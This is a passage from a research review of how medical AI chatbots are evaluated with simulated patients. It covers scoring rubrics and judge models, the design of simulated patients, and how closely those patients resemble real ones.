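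Nearly every model scored low on "limitation disclosure", and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10%, or an average mark of 1.3. This dimension measures whether the model explains that a screening test can miss a disease or give a false alarm, not whether it admits the limits of an AI doctor. It applies only to the 81 patients who came about screening. The omission matters because someone deciding whether to have a mammogram ought to know about false alarms. Some of the low marks may come from the set-up, because the dimension belongs to a category about interpreting test results and the clinical models could not order a test or look one up.

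### Poor reasoning, or reasoning kept silent?

The differential-diagnosis scores are harder to interpret, because nobody asked the models for a differential diagnosis. The models were instructed to hold "a normal, patient-centred medical conversation" in everyday language, and a doctor who does this well doesn't share most of the list with the patient. MedPI's judge sees only the conversation, so it can't distinguish a model that considered an overactive thyroid and dismissed it without saying so from one that never considered it. If the transcript contains no list, all four dimensions are likely to get low marks for the same reason.

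The choice of patients makes this more likely. Only 24 of the 366 came for a diagnosis, 12 about anxiety and 12 about depression, and the model already had that information from the booking form. Reading out a ranked list of rare and dangerous conditions to someone who has come in about anxiety would arguably be bad practice, although some physical diseases cause anxiety and a good doctor would ask about them.

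The differential diagnosis scores may partly measure how much a model thinks aloud, because a talkative model gives the judge more to mark. The results across models also roughly fit this explanation. The Claude models scored near the bottom of the scale for differential diagnosis, while the OpenAI models got their worst marks for saying too much.

Even so, the prompt probably doesn't fully explain the weakness. Rao and colleagues explicitly asked their models for differentials and still found this the weakest stage, although their marking was strict. AIPatient Arena required written reasoning for every diagnosis, and diagnosis was still among its lower-scoring dimensions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.63 out of 5 on diagnosis, which is weak but not close to zero, though the two scales are too different for a proper comparison.

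The models of 2025 were probably rather poor at differential diagnosis, but MedPI's scores can't show how poor. A fairer test would have the model write a private note after the conversation, as doctors do in the medical record, and score the differential in the note. Running the same 24 patients with and without the instruction to write a note would show how much of the low score came from the prompt.

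### Results from AIPatient Arena and AutoMedic

Niu and colleagues tested twelve models, several of them from 2026. The range of average scores on their main set of patients was as follows:

| Dimension | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning skills | 4.43 (HuatuoGPT-o1) | 4.99 (GPT-5.5) |
| Ethical conduct | 4.38 (HuatuoGPT-o1) | 4.93 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Clarity of explanation | 3.80 (Qwen3) | 4.72 (DeepSeek-V3) |
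| Information integration | 3.19 (Qwen3) | 4.21 (GPT-5.5) |
| Medication safety | 3.13 (MedGemma) | 3.78 (Qwen3.5) |
| Diagnosis and reasoning | 2.63 (Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3) | 3.55 (GPT-5.5) |
| Ambiguous answers | 2.57 (MedGemma) | 3.32 (HuatuoGPT-o1) |
| Information coverage | 2.08 (DeepSeek-V3) | 3.02 (Claude Sonnet 4) |

Models did best on how they conducted the conversation and worst on the information they gathered. The gap was clearest in GPT-5.5, which almost never asked a repetitive, confusing or leading question but omitted the patient's past medical history in 93% of consultations and scored only 2.48 for coverage. The mark for questioning skills measures how good a model's questions were, so a model can score highly without asking enough of them.

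The diagnosis score gives more weight to reasoning than to correctness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named an acceptable diagnosis slightly more often than GPT-5.5 (62.4% of cases against 61.1%) but had a lower average diagnosis score (3.04 against 3.55). A completely wrong diagnosis loses only 1.5 points, so a consultation with otherwise flawless reasoning would still score 3.5, which is higher than the average of every model except GPT-5.5. In practice, a wrong diagnosis would usually lead to other deductions too.

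The judge also recorded, without deducting points, whether the conversation contained enough evidence for a correct diagnosis. Depending on the model, about 300 to 330 of the 442 consultations did. In the 190 cases where every model had gathered enough evidence, diagnosis scores were 0.15 to 0.28 points higher than usual. That is a small gain, especially as those cases were probably easier. Medication scores hardly changed, so the models' prescribing errors weren't mainly due to missing the facts needed for a diagnosis.

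GPT-5.5 had the best weighted average, 3.76, followed by GPT-5 with 3.69, Qwen3.5 with 3.64 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 3.63. Qwen3 was last with 3.36. The weights make little difference at the top of the ranking. GPT-5.5 would still lead if they were equal, although Claude Sonnet 4 would rise from joint seventh to fifth.

All twelve models thus score within 0.40 points of each other. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated the smallest difference that can be distinguished from noise on several benchmarks that use judge models, and got values from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a 0–5 scale. AIPatient Arena wasn't one of them, and its itemized deductions may be less noisy than an overall rating. GPT-5.5 also came first on two other sets of patients, 119 from published case reports and 67 from a Chinese hospital. Its lead over Qwen3 is therefore probably real, at least as scored by this judge, which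 belongs to the same family as the top two models. The 0.01-point gap between Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too small to show which is better.

AutoMedic tested models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of exam questions, and no model scored best on every quality. GPT OSS 120b was the most accurate but did poorly on efficiency and empathy. In one conversation printed in the paper, it sent the patient a numbered list of at least eleven questions. Claude Sonnet 4 was clearly the best for empathy, scoring above 0.85 on every question set. OpenBioLLM, a model trained for medicine, was the most efficient, but its accuracy and empathy were weak. Except for HuatuoGPT-o1, medical training didn't seem to help models much in conversation. Oh and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on exam questions made the medical models worse at conversation, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

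The team also asked four medical professionals to rate 30 conversations, 15 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 15 with Llama 3-70B. The experts ranked the two models in the same order as CARE did on all four qualities. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because two models can be ranked in only two ways. On robustness, the models differed by a single failed conversation.

### Do 105 dimensions carry 105 pieces of information?

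MedPI's dimensions almost certainly don't all measure different qualities. Eight are called "personalization", each for a different kind of advice. "Conciseness", "redundancy", and "relevance and brevity" are separate dimensions, so a wordy answer will tend to lose marks several times. Safety and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) are also scored separately. Fajardo and colleagues don't report how strongly the dimensions correlate, but they released all the scores, so anyone could calculate this.

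The judge may add further overlap through a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows the usual advice for avoiding this by having the judge model consider one criterion at a time. MedPI's judge scores each dimension separately, but all the dimensions in a category share the same preliminary discussion, so a harsh discussion will probably lower all of their scores.

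Doctors who rate trainees have the same trouble with the ACGME competencies. *Challenges in measuring ACGME competencies* (Natesan, Batley and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier findings that physicians often base their ratings on a single criterion. *Analysis of Milestone-based End-of-rotation Evaluations for Ten Residents* describes an anesthesiology program in which an average of 51% of evaluations gave the trainee the same score on every competency.

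Judge models vary in how far they do this. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve as essay markers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between the leftover errors on different criteria, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. As a rough guide, if the errors in n scores all correlate at r, the average of those scores is about as precise as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent scores. For 55 scores, that is fewer than four independent scores at a correlation of 0.26, about six at 0.15 and two at 0.49. Essays aren't consultations, so MedPI's figure could be quite different, but adding dimensions evidently steadies an average much less than one might expect from a rubric with 105 dimensions.

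The individual dimensions can still be useful. If a model scores badly on communication, low marks for pacing and high marks for empathy can help a developer see why. Judges also seem to score some qualities fairly independently. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyzed GPT-4o as a judge of general chatbot answers and found that scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together, while scores for safety and conciseness did not follow them closely. A rubric can also keep detailed criteria but report fewer scores. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) has 102 criteria, almost as many as MedPI has dimensions, but its judges check them against the facts of the case and combine them into six scores.

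The published correlations between AIPatient Arena's dimensions are surprisingly low. Across all the models and cases, none exceeded 0.13. Niu and colleagues conclude that each dimension captures something different. They may be partly right, because the rubric assigns each kind of failure to one dimension, which avoids some double counting.

But scores can also fail to correlate because they are noisy or nearly identical. Average scores for questioning skills ranged only from 4.43 to 4.99, which leaves little variation for another dimension to correlate with. In *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests how well models explain hospital discharge instructions, physicians agreed closely on the general level of conversation quality, with an agreement coefficient of 0.87, but their rankings of the same conversations correlated at only 0.21. If two physicians' scores for the same quality can correlate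 that weakly, a correlation below 0.13 between two different qualities is weak evidence that they are separate. Some of AIPatient Arena's dimensions are probably related, since a model that never asks about the patient's history should find it harder to reach the right diagnosis.

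## How is a simulated patient built?

A clinical model can use only what the simulated patient tells it, so its score depends partly on the patient's design. Developers need a source for the case, a persona, a rule for what the patient reveals and when, a way to keep track of the conversation, and ideally some check on the replies. The crudest approach is to paste a vignette into a prompt and tell a language model to act like the patient. This tends to produce a patient who is much too helpful. *PSYCHE* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens because developers train models such as GPT and Claude to be useful assistants, which makes it hard for the models to play people who give incomplete or disorganized answers. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) treats unprompted oversharing as a documented problem with simulated patients.

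### Where the case comes from

Exam questions, which CRAFT-MD and AutoMedic use, are the cheapest source, but a one-paragraph vignette leaves much of what a doctor might ask unanswered.

Simulated patients can be built from hospital records. *PATIENTSIM* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) built 170 patients from MIMIC, a group of databases with de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Each patient has a 24-item profile that includes age, occupation, allergies, medicines, pain level, and the symptoms the person reported or denied. The profiles come from emergency visits with a single diagnosis, limited to five conditions that a doctor can reasonably tell apart by talking to the patient: heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, blocked bowel and stroke.

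A language model built these profiles from discharge summaries. It extracted the symptoms and history, rated how well each profile fitted the diagnosis, and made up plausible details where the record didn't mention things like exercise or living situation. The team dropped the profiles that fitted badly, which removes documentation errors but probably also some of the puzzling patients on whom a clinical model most needs testing. The hospital admitted 164 of the 170 patients, so the set is a poor test of whether a clinical model correctly identifies patients who can safely go home.

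Hindsight is a subtler problem, because whoever writes a discharge summary already knows the diagnosis. A summary of the bus driver's case would probably lead with the black stools and the ibuprofen, and might omit the poor sleep and sore shoulder that he also mentioned. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that text written afterwards contains extra clues to the diagnosis, and that most of them remain when the name of the disease is deleted. Hiding the diagnosis from the simulator changed results by at most 1.4 percentage points. This is mildly reassuring about PatientSim, which gives its simulated patient the diagnosis but forbids the patient to reveal it. The paper recommends writing cases from what staff documented when the patient arrived.

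*VeriSim* (2026) objects to MIMIC for a different reason. Many of its patients were in intensive care, often sedated or on ventilators, so a fluent conversation based on their records is partly fictional. This objection mostly doesn't apply to PatientSim, which used emergency visits and excluded records that mentioned coma or slurred speech. More than half of its patients had walked in. The objection may apply more to AIPatient Arena, which also uses intensive-care records, although many of those patients could presumably speak when they first arrived.

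Synthetic records avoid using real patients' data. Synthea is a program that generates artificial patients and their health records, and Fajardo and colleagues used a modified version for MedPI. Each record lists diagnoses, medicines, allergies, test results and vital signs over time, but contains no doctors' notes. A record can show that a woman has a seizure disorder, but not what her seizures feel like. In the team's sample conversation, a patient with this disorder describes a rising feeling and a metallic taste before her seizures. These are realistic warning signs, but a language model presumably supplied them. The team acknowledges that the patient population is also unusual. Two-thirds of the patients are Asian, and only 12% are between 35 and 64.

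A language model can also write the whole case, though someone should check the result. *PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026) used a judge model to review generated profiles of therapy clients, and the judge regularly found gaps and contradictions. One profile described a client, Grace, as coping with stress by spending time with friends, but also as isolated since her divorce and convinced that she must handle everything alone. A clinical model that asked Grace about her friends could get either answer.

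### Giving the patient a persona

The same facts can come from very different people. PatientSim varies its patients in four ways:

- Personality: neutral, impatient, distrustful, overanxious, overly positive or verbose.
- English: basic, intermediate or advanced.
- Recall of medical history: high or low.
- Confusion: normal or high.

The first three settings give 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations, and one highly confused patient brings the total to 37 personas. This patient has a neutral personality, intermediate English and high recall, because confusion would otherwise be hard to separate from the other traits.

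Each setting adds instructions to the prompt. An overly positive patient plays symptoms down, and a distrustful one refuses to answer questions that seem unnecessary. A patient with basic English gets sample lists of words that it does and doesn't understand, and keeps saying "What?" until the question is simple enough. The confused patient at first gives unrelated answers and becomes clearer every four or five turns if the doctor is reassuring. Most patients may use up to three short sentences per reply, and verbose ones up to eight.

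*DischargeBench* also sets education and health literacy separately, so a patient can have a college degree and still struggle to turn a discharge plan into a daily routine.

Personas change the difficulty of a case. For example, if the bus driver has low recall, he may forget that he takes apixaban. Two clinical models are therefore comparable only if they meet the same mix of personas. Personas can also introduce false information. *VeriSim* points out that a model told to act forgetful might invent a timeline instead of leaving details out.

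### PSYCHE: a profile that is also the answer key

In psychiatry, the way a patient talks is part of the evidence, so the persona and the case are hard to separate. PSYCHE generates them together. The user enters a diagnosis, an age and a sex, and GPT-4o writes the patient in three steps, each building on the last:

1. The profile resembles a psychiatrist's notes, with the complaint, present illness, family history, relationships, and risk of suicide or violence.
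2. The history is a life story that fills in what the short entries leave out.
3. The behavior section describes mood, speech, thinking and insight into the illness. It follows the mental status examination, the standard way for psychiatrists to record how a patient comes across in an interview.

The team set some entries in advance for each disorder. Without these preset entries, GPT-4o tended to give simulated patients a low or moderate suicide risk, even though many people with major depression are at high risk.

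Lee and colleagues' early prototype was too cooperative, even when instructed not to be. It recited the profile in technical language, talked too much and never hesitated. They told the next version that its symptoms were not neatly organized in its mind, and instructed it to hesitate and use vague, everyday words. If the profile included reduced speech, they instructed it to answer in about one to three words. In a sample interview, the depressed patient disclosed a past suicide attempt and a current plan only when the interviewer asked directly.

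After the interview, the clinical model has to report each element separately, such as the patient's mood, insight and suicidal plans. PSYCHE compares these reports with the entries it used to build the patient. Entries about suicide, self-harm and violence have a weight of 5, observed behavior 2, and facts such as what triggered the illness 1. If the clinical model underestimates the risk of self-harm or violence, it gets zero for that entry, but it can get partial credit for an overestimate.

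This method provides an answer key, but it works only if the patient shows what the key contains. Ten psychiatrists interviewed simulated patients with seven disorders, and on average 93% of the psychiatrists judged that a given element came across as intended. However, the bipolar patient's profile included a high risk of homicide, and all ten psychiatrists found that the patient failed to show it. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's content policies interfered. A clinical model that interviewed this patient and reasonably reported a low risk would score zero on one of the most heavily weighted entries in the key.

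The behavior section does seem to help. When the team removed it, the psychiatrists rated the patient's emotional expression as significantly less faithful.

### What the patient reveals, and when

PatientSim's prompt tells the patient to reveal details gradually and not to share everything unasked. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) reports that the patient's replies still often contain enough detail for a diagnosis. It therefore tells the patient to be less specific about where a symptom is, what it feels like, when it began, how long it lasts and what makes it better or worse. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) uses a stricter rule. If the clinical model asks about symptoms in general, the patient gives only the main complaint.

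The bus driver shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose the clinical model asks whether he takes any regular medicines. A patient who answers only what is asked mentions the blood thinner and stops. A patient who volunteers everything also brings up the ibuprofen and the black stools. Almost any current model would then send him to hospital. The same model, asking the same question, might score as follows (the marks are invented, and the percentages use MedPI's formula):

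| | Answers only what is asked | Volunteers everything |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of explanation | 4 | 4 |
| History-taking | 2 | 4 |
| Disposition | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 44% | 100% |

The model's questioning was no better in the second conversation. A careful judge would still give it 2 for history-taking, but its average would be 78% because the patient volunteered the facts it needed for the disposition. The talkative patient also hides differences between models. A model that asked about bleeding and over-the-counter drugs could score 100% with either patient. It would lead the first model by 56 points with the reticent patient, but with the talkative one it would lead by only 22 points if the judge was careful and by nothing otherwise.

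A simulated patient can also be too reticent. "Have you noticed anything else unusual?" is a good question, and a real bus driver might well mention his stools in response, but a simulated one following the strictest rules would probably just repeat that he is tired.

Some designs try to make disclosure more natural. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), the patient has an agenda of items to raise. After answering the doctor, it considers whether to raise the next one, and its own questions stay open until the doctor has properly answered them. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) describes an earlier simulator in which the patient gradually reveals medical facts in response to repeated, targeted questions, and criticizes it for ignoring whether the doctor has earned the patient's trust.

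### The State-Aware Patient Simulator

A model instructed to withhold facts about a patient may still reveal them, because they are in its prompt. A safer design selects the relevant fact first and gives only that fact to the model that writes the reply. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, called SAPS.

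After the opening message, a language model classifies everything the clinical model writes in up to three steps. It decides whether the message is a question, advice, a request for a physical action, an off-topic remark or a conclusion. If it is a question or advice, the classifier decides whether it is specific or vague. If it is specific, the classifier looks for an answer in the patient's record and copies out the relevant passage. Including the opening, this gives ten types of message, each with its own kind of reply:

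| What the clinical model does | What the patient does |
|---|---|
| Opens the conversation | States the main complaint |
| Asks a specific question that the record answers | Gives that answer |
| Asks a specific question that the record doesn't answer | Says no or expresses uncertainty |
| Asks a vague question | Asks for a more specific one |
| Recommends a test or treatment whose result is in the record | Reports the result |
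| Recommends one whose result isn't in the record | Has no result to report |
| Gives vague advice | Asks for specifics |
| Asks for a physical action, such as opening the mouth | Points out that the consultation is online |
| Changes the subject | Returns to the medical problem |
| Ends the conversation | Doesn't reply |

Another model then writes the reply using the copied passage, the rule for that type of message and the conversation so far. The team added the rule about vague questions because it had found that clinical models could get more information by asking them repeatedly.

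Liao and colleagues tested SAPS on 4,000 questions based on 50 hospital cases. It behaved more like people playing the patient than GPT-4 did with an ordinary prompt, and it did better than GPT-4 on all six measures. One of these measured how much the patient's answers included information from parts of the record that the question hadn't asked about.

The case is hard because the bus driver doesn't think of ibuprofen as a medicine. SAPS has no way to represent this, so a search of his record for "medicines" could easily return the ibuprofen along with the apixaban.

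Its bigger weakness is how it replies to questions that the record doesn't answer. In one printed conversation, the patient has a lump on her ear that has been bleeding on and off for three months. The clinical model asks whether it has grown or hardened. SAPS finds nothing about this in the record, so it has the patient reply that she has noticed no change. This reassuring answer may be false, but the team's honesty measure would still pass it because it only checks for a word of denial.

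Such replies were probably common. In a separate set of 50 hospital cases, about 91% of the questions from GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) were specific, but only 23% drew information from the record. If both figures are shares of all its questions, about two-thirds got a denial or an expression of uncertainty. *DIPSY* (2026), a newer psychiatric simulator, also matches each question to the patient's profile before replying and allows either response when nothing matches. Uncertainty is less misleading than denial, but it is unrealistic when the question is about something a patient would know, such as whether her ear hurts.

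### MedPI's patient: memory and mood

SAPS keeps track of the conversation so far but does not model changes in the patient's mood. *EmoPatient* (2026) notes that most simulators still treat emotion as peripheral. MedPI is an exception.

Fajardo and colleagues turn events from the Synthea record into memories. Each memory has a numerical representation of its meaning, scores on 27 emotions, an importance score, and the times when the system created and last used it. During the conversation, the system retrieves memories based on their meaning, recency, importance and emotion. A memory's recency score decays exponentially over time.

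For emotion, the system uses Tanimoto similarity. For two lists of scores, a and b, this is

T(a, b) = a·b ÷ (|a|² + |b|² − a·b)

where a·b is the sum of the products of matching scores, and |a|² is the sum of the squares of the scores in a. The result is 1 only when the lists are identical, so it depends on the strength of the emotions as well as their kind.

Suppose emotions are scored only on fear and sadness, and the frightened bus driver scores 8 for fear and 2 for sadness. His memory of learning about his irregular heartbeat scores 6 and 3, so the similarity is 54 ÷ (68 + 45 − 54), or 0.92. His memory of buying ibuprofen scores 1 and 0, so the similarity is 8 ÷ (68 + 1 − 8), or 0.13. Other things being equal, he would talk about his heart rather than his painkillers. A question clearly about painkillers could still bring up the ibuprofen.

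After every message from the clinical model, a separate language model reads the persona, the recent conversation and the retrieved memories. It then scores each of the patient's emotions from −10 to 10. These include anxiety, relief, nostalgia and aesthetic appreciation. The prompt includes instructions to react strongly, such as "DO NOT CONTAIN YOURSELF". The new scores affect what the patient remembers and says next.

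Fajardo and colleagues report that their simulated patients became more anxious when the doctor had a poor bedside manner, resisted intrusive questions from doctors who hadn't built rapport, and timed their disclosures according to how trustworthy the doctor seemed. If so, a model's bedside manner affects how much of the patient's history it gets, as it would in a clinic. But these observations were informal, and the team doesn't report comparing these patients with one that lacked the emotion scores.

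Simulating the patient's emotions doesn't prevent oversharing either. When the clinical model asks the patient with seizures what is on her mind, she immediately says that the seizures have become more frequent and come mid-morning, and that she wants to discuss nerve-stimulation devices, diets and surgery. Someone who has had epilepsy for years might well say all this, but it leaves the clinical model less to find out.

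A changing mood also makes the test harder to repeat. Two clinical models may start with the same patient, but if one makes a clumsy remark early, the patient will be more guarded with it from then on.

### Checking the replies

Kyung and colleagues checked PatientSim's replies after the conversations ended. A judge model picked out the sentences that contained information and compared them with the patient's profile. When Llama 3.3 70B played the patient, only 1.9% of the sentences about something in the profile contradicted it. However, about 39% of the informative sentences included something that the profile didn't mention. The sample that clinicians reviewed had roughly 16 such sentences per conversation.

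The team deliberately allowed such additions because a patient who keeps refusing to answer ends the conversation early. Four clinicians rated the additions 3.91 out of 4 for plausibility on average.

But a plausible detail can still distort the test. If the clinical model asks the bus driver about stomach pain and his file doesn't mention it, "yes, a bit" and "no" are both plausible answers for a man with a bleeding stomach. Only the first is a useful clue, so one model may get more help than another by luck. Running each conversation several times, as CRAFT-MD did, averages out some of this variation.

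A simulator can also make every reply traceable to the patient's record. In *TeleMedBench*, the clinical record overrides the case summary when the two conflict. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) goes further and numbers every fact in the record. The simulator has to pick the facts that answer the question, put them into the patient's own words (so "individual psychotherapy" becomes "talked to someone"), and tag each phrase with the number of the fact it came from. The system removes the tags before the clinical model sees the reply. When the clinical model gets something wrong, researchers can use the tags to tell whether it misunderstood the patient or the patient misstated the record.

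### Choosing a design

A tightly scripted patient gives nearly the same information whenever a model asks the same thing, which makes comparisons fairer. But its replies are stiff. It may respond to "Where do you feel uncomfortable?" by asking for a more specific question, which few real patients would do. PatientSim and MedPI produce livelier patients, but those patients also report symptoms that aren't in the written case.

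A reasonable compromise is to fix the facts that affect the diagnosis or disposition and leave the wording to the model. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* sets similar goals. The patient should preserve important facts, relevant denials, severity and timing, and researchers should be able to tell embellishment from what the source supports. For the bus driver, the case writer would decide in advance whether he has stomach pain, but the model could decide how he complains about his knee.

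The choice of simulator can make a large difference even when the case stays the same. Sabour and colleagues ran four simulators of therapy clients on the same 50 cases, with the same AI therapist. A judge model rated how well the clients avoided being too forthcoming, and gave PATIENT-Ψ 2.44 out of 5 and CARS 3.70. PATIENT-Ψ's replies were also more than three times as long. Only the CARS clients could end a session, and when the team substituted a dismissive therapist, they left after an average of 5.1 of the 15 turns. The team warns that judge models can misjudge realism, but the reply lengths and early exits are simple counts. Scores from two frameworks are therefore hard to compare even if both use the same cases.

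Privacy may determine the choice between real and synthetic records. Kyung and colleagues released PatientSim's profiles in October 2025 through PhysioNet, a repository for medical data, but only to users with approved credentials. Testing a commercial model on these profiles also means sending details about real, though de-identified, people to a cloud service. The team used services that met the terms of the data agreement and opted out of human review for GPT-4o mini. MedPI doesn't use real patients' records, so Fajardo and colleagues could publish every conversation for anyone to check.

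## How closely do simulated patients resemble real ones?

Simulated patients mostly keep to the facts of their case, but they don't behave much like people. Researchers use the word fidelity for both qualities: case fidelity means keeping to the facts, and behavioral fidelity means talking and acting as a real patient would. If the retired bus driver says he takes warfarin instead of apixaban, he has the facts wrong, however natural he sounds. If he names apixaban correctly, describes his two weeks of tiredness in order and thanks the doctor for a thoughtful question, he matches his file but doesn't talk like most retired bus drivers.

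Simulated patients seem to follow their cases fairly closely, at least on questions that the case file covers. In CRAFT-MD, dermatologists almost never found a wrong answer from the simulated patient, and PatientSim's patients rarely contradicted their profiles. In DischargeBench, physicians approved of the simulated patient in at least 91% of their ratings on each of five criteria, with the most disagreement on personality.

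Some recent rating forms score the two kinds of fidelity separately. The form in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* has one item for the facts of the case and others for whether the patient talks like a patient rather than a clinician and has plausible memory and insight. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark based on real general-practice records, two senior physicians judged both kinds in 32 conversations. They thought a real patient could plausibly have said 93.8% of the simulated patient's turns. This is an easy standard to meet, because a simulated patient can be plausible in every turn and still be too fluent overall or too similar to other simulated patients.

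### Comparisons with human speech

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) put models in the place of patient actors, using 21 transcripts of clinicians interviewing the actors about breathing problems. Annotators extracted the facts of each case into a case file, and ten models then used these files to answer the clinicians' original questions, 1,095 turns in all. Most of the models conveyed much the same content as the actors, partly because the case files came from the same transcripts.

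The replies differed more in style. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 words and Mixtral-8x7B, an older open-weight model, averaged 89.7. All ten models used a more varied vocabulary and fewer interjections and fillers than the actors did.

The simulated patients also stuck more closely to the question. The team measured how similar each reply was in meaning to the question before it, and every model scored higher than the actors. A real patient might wander from the question and give the doctor an unprompted clue. For example, a bus driver who is asked how he is sleeping might say he's fine apart from getting up with stomach trouble.

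The findings on emotion are less certain. An automatic classifier rated the simulated patients neutral about 18 percentage points less often than the actors, and found more fear, sadness and disgust in their replies. But it also found disgust in 13.5% of the actors' replies, and in interviews about coughing it may have been reacting to mentions of phlegm. The team didn't check any of its measures against clinicians' judgments.

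Differences like these are hard to spot in a single reply. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, 2026) reports that participants identified simulated patients' replies less accurately than chance. Other differences appear only over a whole conversation or across many patients.

One difference is how quickly the patient gets better. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, April 2026) compared simulated patients with depression to human speakers in acted and crowdsourced conversations. Seven language models each played the patient in two simulators, PATIENT-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, while another model played the counselor. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human speakers were still going over their problem without much reflection. The simulated patients began moving on to insight and change by about the third turn, and their mood improved almost as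 fast. Their messages were also longer, averaging between 64 and 319 words, compared with 18 for the human speakers.

Some of that rapid recovery could be a response to the AI counselor, which the human speakers never talked to. The findings held with a different counselor model, but it was also an AI.

Hoang and colleagues also showed pairs of simulated conversations to 20 mental health professionals. In 92% of the pairs, the majority preferred the conversation from the simulator that PSI-Bench had ranked higher, although the team had only paired simulators at least four places apart in the ranking. The professionals described the less realistic patients as too polished and self-aware. Using a larger model did not reliably make the patients more realistic. In both simulators, the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open-weight model resembled people less than the 20-billion-parameter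 version did.

### Too much alike

Real patients with the same condition differ from one another far more than simulated ones do. *The Average Patient* (November 2026) compared patients simulated by 17 models with real people who had the same total scores on the same symptom questionnaires. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, asks about nine symptoms of depression and gives a total from 0 to 27. Two people can reach the same total with different symptoms. For example, one might sleep badly and have lost interest in things, while the other feels worthless and can't concentrate.

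The simulated patients were told only how severe their depression was, and they tended to report at least some degree of every symptom. At total scores from 15 to 24, at least 99% of their responses included all of the first eight symptoms (the ninth item asks about thoughts of death or self-harm), compared with 47% to 62% for real respondents. Across the questionnaires, real people varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients.

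The study also checked whether people pretending to be patients underuse the answer "not at all" as much as models do. It used data on 39 healthy students whom researchers had told to fake an injury for money. These students answered "not at all" to questions about post-traumatic symptoms 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. For models playing an injured student, the ratio was never above 0.37. The comparison rests on one small dataset, but it suggests that people and models imitate patients differently.

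Simulated patients resemble real ones more closely when the case file is fuller. When researchers gave the simulator a real person's questionnaire answers to put into words, the interviews recovered half to two-thirds of the variation in those answers. Some of what looks like poor role-play is therefore probably due to too little detail in the case file.

### Comparisons with real patients' words

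Most of the human speech in these studies comes from actors or crowd workers, because real consultations are private. For *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions*, however, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained conversations with 150 outpatients at a Chinese gastroenterology clinic. They gave seven models the doctors' questions and compared the answers with what the patients had said. The wording overlapped little. Without the team's own improvements, the best model scored 0.043 on BLEU-4, a standard measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. But two real patients with the same illness would also word their answers differently, and without a score comparing real patients with each other, it is hard to tell whether 0.043 is too low.

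A model also wrote many of the reference answers. To balance the mix of personalities, the team used Qwen2.5-72B to generate more cases, which experts then reviewed. These variants make up about three-quarters of the final 591 cases. Qwen2.5-72B later scored highest for overlap with the reference answers, perhaps partly because it had written many of them.

A judge model gave nearly the same marks for factual consistency and naturalness (3.90 and 3.91 out of 5 for Qwen2.5-72B). The judge, a smaller Qwen model, probably didn't separate the two qualities well, so the similar marks are weak evidence against the idea that simulators are better at facts than at sounding natural. Jiang and colleagues themselves found the replies medically reasonable but too formal, too uniform and emotionally flat.

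### Too agreeable

Physicians who read whole conversations notice a more specific problem. For Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo played patients with a chronic cough or diabetes in 60 conversations. Three physicians, all members of the research team, then rated each one, giving 180 ratings. The average for overall authenticity was 4.7 out of 6, which is respectable for models of that age. The raters also recorded what made a conversation less convincing:

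| Problem | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Wordy, or unusual choice of words | 52% |
| Overly agreeable | 31% |
| Repeated the question in the answer | 26% |
| Easily convinced by the clinician | 19% |
| Not offended or confused by a poor clinician | 18% |
| Volunteered too much | 16% |

In 59% of the ratings, the physicians said the simulated patient stated a preference, made a clear choice or challenged a recommendation. But reluctance was harder to convey than eagerness. With GPT-4 Turbo, the raters recognized the patient who wanted more tests and treatment 77% of the time, but recognized the one who wanted to avoid them only 42% of the time. They more often thought the reluctant patient had no opinion. They recognized reluctance 73% of the time when the patient had a concrete reason for it, a shortage of money.

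Making simulated patients vaguer seems to make them more realistic. In *Think Like a Doctor*, three physicians compared replies from a deliberately vague patient with PatientSim's in 41 situations. They preferred the vaguer reply in 46.3% of cases and PatientSim's in 24.4%. The vaguer patient still behaved oddly in some ways, such as offering its own theory of the diagnosis.

### The customer-service comparison

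The largest test of simulators against people comes from customer service, not medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) used 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent helps a simulated customer. The study recruited 451 people online to play the customers, with three attempting each task, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

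The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, with a success rate as high as 77.8%.

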